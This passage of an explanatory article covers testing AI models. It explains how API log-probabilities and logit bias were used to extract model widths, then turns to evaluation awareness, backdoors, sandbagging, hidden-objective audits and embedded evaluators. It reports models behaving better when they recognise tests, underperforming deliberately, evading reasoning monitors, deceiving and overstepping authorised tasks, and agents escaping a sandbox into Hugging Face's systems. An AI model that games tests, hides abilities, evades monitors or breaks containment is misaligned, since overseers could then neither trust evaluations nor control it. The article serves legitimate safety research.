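The third row of scores is twice the first plus three times the second. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows, so the tester can conclude that the scores come from two hidden numbers. In a real model, the tester collects scores for more and more prompts until further rows are only combinations of earlier ones. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, this happened at almost exactly 2,048 rows, its true width. Because computers round numbers, the tester looks for a sharp drop in how much each further row adds.

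Commercial APIs did not return the scores themselves. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time to bring them into the top five alongside a reference token. Within one reply, each logarithm differs from the token's biased score by the same amount, which cancels when one is subtracted from another. For a chosen token *i* and the reference token *R*,

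score of *i* − score of *R* = log probability of *i* − log probability of *R* − *B*

Each query therefore gave four scores relative to the reference. The tester needs scores for more tokens than the model's width, but not for the whole vocabulary. For a width of 2,048, scoring about 2,050 tokens on each of about 2,050 prompts takes roughly a million queries.

The method found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, for one or two dollars each. It also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those for GPT-3.5.

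The calculation gives only a lower limit on the width, much as a record of outputs gives a lower limit on a machine's number of states. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but the method gave 757 because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions. A provider could also make a model look wider than it is by adding random numbers to the hidden state.

The same data reveal the final matrix, except for an ambiguity that no query can resolve. Multiplying the matrix by a rotation and the hidden states by the reverse rotation leaves every score unchanged. The ambiguity is far greater in earlier layers. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. Two models with different numbers of units in that layer could also produce identical outputs.

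OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made the attack harder or more expensive. Later interfaces have sometimes returned less information. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, the API gave no token probabilities, and ChatGPT showed only a summary of the model's reasoning. Such limits protect a company's design, but they also remove evidence that customers could use to check which model they are getting. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking a model's identity from its reasoning summaries alone, but warns that writing style is weak evidence against a realistic substitution because similar models often behave alike.

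## Testing AI models that may behave differently in use, from 2022 to today

A customer who checks which model a provider is running assumes that the provider treats test prompts like any others. Similarly, anyone who tests a model's safety assumes that the model will act in use as it did in the test. This assumption failed on a large scale with a much simpler program, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of programming the cars to recognise the official laboratory test and run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

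Volkswagen's engineers had to write that rule, but an AI model can behave differently in use without one, because real users may send inputs that testers never tried. Someone involved in the training may also have planted a trigger, a rare input that makes the model depart from its usual behaviour. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, also uses the term for any resulting change in behaviour. The difference matters because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise.

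In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a company that trains a model for a client and secretly keeps a way to change its output, called a backdoor. They proved that, if standard digital signatures are secure, the company can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient tester who can query both the altered and unaltered versions will find an input on which they differ. For some simple kinds of network, and under other cryptographic assumptions, even a client with the weights and the training data cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. These results show that deliberate sabotage by people is possible, but they don't show that it is common.

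### Signs that models recognise tests

Most evidence of evaluation awareness comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer and from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of evaluation awareness of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester.

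In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo, an outside assessor, had tested an early version of the model and found that it mentioned being in a test very often. Apollo gave no formal verdict because it thought the results would reveal little about the model's aims without much more work. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of evaluation awareness, and found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026).

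The percentages come from different models and tests, so they don't form a single trend. They also reflect only what a model writes down, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading models' written reasoning, and warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning nobody can read.

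A model may remark that it is being tested without this affecting its behaviour. To measure the effect, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and keep everything else the same. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Similarly, when Anthropic suppressed internal signals connected with evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests. A good score from such a model partly measures how it acts when it is aware of being tested.

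Training may encourage models to behave differently in tests than in use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what a grader would like over what the user had asked for as reward-based training continued. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, see a new form of an old problem, in which people improve a measure instead of what it is supposed to track. They add that models can detect what a test is for.

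The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models could sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, when told to. The institute had not seen any model do so unprompted, but this finding is hard to interpret because a model that sandbagged well would have looked like a weaker model. The report also predates the strongest models of 2026.

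Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that tests must allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, and they use game theory to work out what tests of such models can reveal. Suppose a model would gain 1 unit by misbehaving in use and lose 9 by misbehaving in a test. If it cannot tell which it is in, it gains on average from misbehaving only if it puts the chance of a test below 10%. If the tester keeps that estimate above 10%, the model will behave well in both tests and use. If the model can tell the two apart, it will pass every test and misbehave in use, so its passes will give no information about how it behaves in use. Realistic tests alone may not be enough, because once a model has millions of users, real requests vastly outnumber tests, and the model could reasonably guess that any particular request is real.

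### How many random tests it takes to meet a trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how far wrong a tester can go. The model in question is unsafe on trigger inputs and gives exactly the same replies as a safe model on all others. The results use four quantities:

- ε is the share of trigger inputs among the test inputs.
- δ is their share among the inputs in real use, which is larger.
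- L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the number of queries.

In one of Srivastava's examples, a company tests a self-driving car on data that contain very little snow, and a customer then drives it in a region where it snows all the time. For that customer, ε is small and δ is close to 1.

Suppose the tester draws *m* inputs at random from the test distribution and then estimates the average harm the model will do in use. The probability that every input misses the triggers is (1 − ε)^*m*. If that happens, the tester has the same replies in hand whether the model is safe or unsafe, although the harm in use differs by δL. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the two models. Srivastava's proof gives a slightly weaker figure. For at least one of the models, the average error is at least

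(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

If ε is one in a million, δ is 1% and L is 1, a tester who runs 100,000 random tests still has about a 90% chance of seeing no trigger, and the formula gives an error of at least 0.23 percentage points. The most likely result is that the model passes every test, even though it does serious harm in 1% of cases in use.

To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger, the tester needs ln(20)/ε tests. When ε is one in a million, this is about 3 million tests, which is the 3/*N* bound solved for *N*. In Srivastava's example, ε is one in a thousand and the tester needs 2,996 tests. The tester also has to notice that the reply was wrong.

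Srivastava stresses that these are worst cases and do not imply that typical models contain such triggers. Testers can also do better than sampling at random by choosing conditions they think might matter, such as snow when testing a car.

### Chosen queries, secret keys and samples from use

For testers who choose each query in light of earlier replies, Srivastava scatters the triggers so evenly over all possible inputs that no choice is better than any other. With *m* queries, the chance of hitting a trigger is at most *m*ε, and the average error is at least

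(εL/4) × (1 − *m*ε)

This formula is far less worrying than the earlier one because it has ε in place of δ. If ε is one in a million, the bound cannot exceed one in 4 million. Triggers scattered this evenly are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so a tester who misses them has overlooked a risk of about one in a million. The result does not show that a resourceful tester could miss something that users will encounter every day.

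Srivastava derives a large gap between testing and use, but only under the cryptographic assumption that some one-way functions become easy to reverse with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can produce trigger inputs, while a tester without it has almost no chance of finding one. Nobody has proved this assumption, but a bigger limitation is that Srivastava's argument also assumes every input in real use comes from somebody with the key. That could describe sabotage by an insider, but not a public chatbot whose users type whatever they like. The concealment would also fail if the tester obtained even one real input, because sending it to the model would expose the unsafe behaviour.

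White-box access, according to Srivastava, gets around these limits. The tester uses a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the model is treating an input as a trigger. Let *a* be the share of triggers that the probe identifies correctly, *b* the share of other inputs that it identifies correctly, and γ = *a* + *b* − 1. To estimate the harm in use to within *r*, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

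18 × ln(12/η) / (γ²*r*²)

samples from real use, and as many from testing. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an *r* of 1% and an η of 5%, this comes to about 1.5 million of each.

The comparison is unfair, however, because the other testers had no samples from real use, and the advantage in this theorem comes from those samples rather than from the probe. A tester who had them could ignore the model's internals, send each sample to the model and average the harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava's proof also uses, about 18,400 samples would be enough for the same accuracy.

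Samples of real use would also help with evaluation awareness. Here ε is the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use, and testers can raise it by replaying recorded requests. Before a release, however, the only recorded requests are those sent to earlier models or made by the developer's staff, and outsiders rarely see either.

### Why a failed test does not prove inability

People who test for dangerous abilities often hope to show that a model lacks one. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that queries alone cannot show this. The theory describes testers and models by the inputs they can tell apart. Each has a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members look the same to that tester or model.

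A tester might show a model photographs of a crow and a raven and ask it to name each bird.

| Model | Reply to the crow | Reply to the raven | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the difference and replies honestly | crow | raven | pass |
| Sees no difference | crow | crow | fail |
| Sees the difference and hides it | crow | crow | fail |

A model that cannot tell the two photographs apart must give the same reply to both, so it gets one wrong. Passing therefore shows that the model can tell them apart. The tester can conclude from a failure that the model lacks this ability only by assuming that the model is not hiding it, because a model that hides the ability gives the same replies as one that lacks it.

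Further tests will not expose a concealing model that always imitates a weaker one. Mahran proves that if a model can draw every distinction a weaker model draws, it can in principle give the same reply to every input, and a tester who sees only behaviour cannot then tell the two apart. A longer experiment would eventually have exposed Moore's larger machines, but it cannot expose an exact imitation.

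Tests are also limited by what the tester can perceive. A tester who cannot tell a raven from a rook cannot mark a test of whether a model can. A pass therefore sets only a minimum on what the model can distinguish. Failure, meanwhile, is a poor sign of concealment. A tester who treats every failure as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) will wrongly accuse models that are simply weak, and will miss a model that passes while hiding abilities the tester lacks.

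The theory assumes that a model's reply depends only on the present input. If the model picks its words partly at random, Mahran counts the random number as part of the input. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh, as long as a whole conversation counts as one input, but not for an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next. Such an agent could pass the bird test without seeing any difference, by replying "crow" the first time and "raven" the second. The tester would have to repeat the photographs in random order to rule this out.

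Even without memory, a model may pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It might have separated the photographs by file size. Mahran notes that a program that only copies its input distinguishes every input from every other, regardless of what it understands. A model must draw a distinction to do a task that depends on it, but drawing the distinction is not enough to do the task.

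The theorem about imitation also proves only that a suitable way of replying exists, not that a real model could work it out. A sandbagging model would have to know which mistakes a weaker one makes. If it guessed badly, a tester who knew how honest weak models behave might notice the unusual mistakes, though these alone would not prove concealment.

### An experiment with deliberate underperformance

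In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black, Dillon Bowen and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in real models. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones.

Methods that used only queries failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, as Mahran's theory would predict. Some methods that read the models' internals looked more promising, but training the models a little further worked best. A single correct example of the task was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full ability.

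The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This is a serious drawback for testers trying to expose concealment, but less of one for those who only want to know what a model can do. Mahran's theorem does not rule out the method, because it covers testers who observe a model's behaviour, and training changes the model. Outsiders can use the method only if the developer lets them train the model.

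### Blind audits of models with planted traits

Researchers can measure how well testers find hidden traits in a model by planting one and not telling the testers what it is. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

1. They invented 52 quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. One was a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They taught a language model about all of them.
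2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the quirks. It then exploited the other five as well, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 habits.
3. They trained it not to admit to this aim.
4. Four teams, who knew nothing of all this, had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only send queries, did not discover it. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret.

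This result favours deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If exactly one team was going to fail by chance, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with only queries. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. In a follow-up by researchers who already knew the answer, some techniques that used only queries also revealed a good deal.

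*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, made the exercise much larger by using an AI agent as the tester. The benchmark has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 traits in four ways. The traits include excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its trait when asked directly. The researchers gave the agent different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the trait with each set.

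Here the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to produce a wide variety of prompts. Tools for reading internals helped in some cases, but a tool that gave good evidence when tested alone often did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a trait, and the agent had more trouble with traits learned from example conversations than with those learned from written documents.

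*AuditBench* therefore weakens the case that testers must see inside a model to find a hidden trait, at least when the tester is an AI agent that may not use such evidence well. Neither experiment shows whether this holds for models that can tell they are being tested. The models with planted traits mostly did not disclose them, but still showed them if the tester found the right prompt. A model that dropped a trait whenever it noticed an audit would be much harder to catch from outside.

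### What looking inside can miss

Tools for examining a model's internals also have limits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal processes produce its behaviour. They think behavioural safety measures are not robust against sophisticated failures such as deception, but they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

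Mahran's theory suggests one reason to be cautious about probes. A probe reduces a huge amount of internal activity to something simple, such as a yes or no, so it may give the same reading for two internal conditions that the model treats differently. A difference in readings shows that the conditions differ, but the tester learns little from identical readings unless the probe preserves everything about the activity it reads. Finding no sign of deception with a probe is therefore inconclusive in much the same way as finding none by questioning the model.

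Several imperfect sources of evidence can be useful together. Suppose a model can write anything in its reasoning but cannot alter the system's log of its commands. If the reasoning describes reading a file but the log shows that the model deleted it, a tester who compares the two will notice. Mahran proves that if the tester checks the sources against one another, a model that controls one source can use it to hide only what none of the others show. By the same argument, a second monitor adds nothing if it detects only what the first one does.

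### A release that OpenAI stopped

Tests can affect decisions without being conclusive. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026).

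Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones like these. A model that deceives people in a test has shown that it can deceive, whether or not it recognised the test. The episode does not show how often such tests miss a problem. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, with access that outsiders may not have.

OpenAI's "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026) reports that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so it is unclear from these figures alone how much of its improvement would carry over to a real workplace.

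### The dispute over auditors' access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors should have deeper access to AI models. They said white-box access lets auditors search for failures more effectively, interpret what a model is doing and train it further to reveal hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see material from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, to help them choose better tests. In May 2026 Apollo cited evaluation awareness as another reason to give outsiders white-box access.

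The debate soon moved from access to models to access to companies. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* reports that a model OpenAI had not yet released was partly responsible, and that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page account of the incident. In September, the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

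Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and a badly behaved model could do damage in that time, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Querying the finished model cannot reveal these. Apollo's third reason is evaluation awareness.

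Srivastava's theorems, read critically, give this some support. In them, a sample of real use helped a tester most, and records of internal use are the nearest equivalent before a release. But Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Others doubted that access would be enough. A few days before Apollo's post, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, asked how anyone could ensure that such access would produce useful results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that talk of verifying and auditing was premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to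 tell whether training simply taught it to do so.

This objection is no reason to prefer black-box testing, which has the same problem and gives evaluators less information. It does mean that an embedded evaluator with no agreed method may produce impressions instead of findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly accepts the point. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute in public reports, and it concedes that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

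Evaluators who work inside a company may also lose their independence from it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. Mahran's result about monitors supports choosing evaluators with different expertise, since evaluators who notice the same things add little to one another.

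OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. Under one of them, six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether people could detect it by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo agreed beforehand on limits to this access.

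Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling different commitments, under an agreement called the White House Accord. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers of its reports should be able to learn what kinds of evidence the evaluators could not see.
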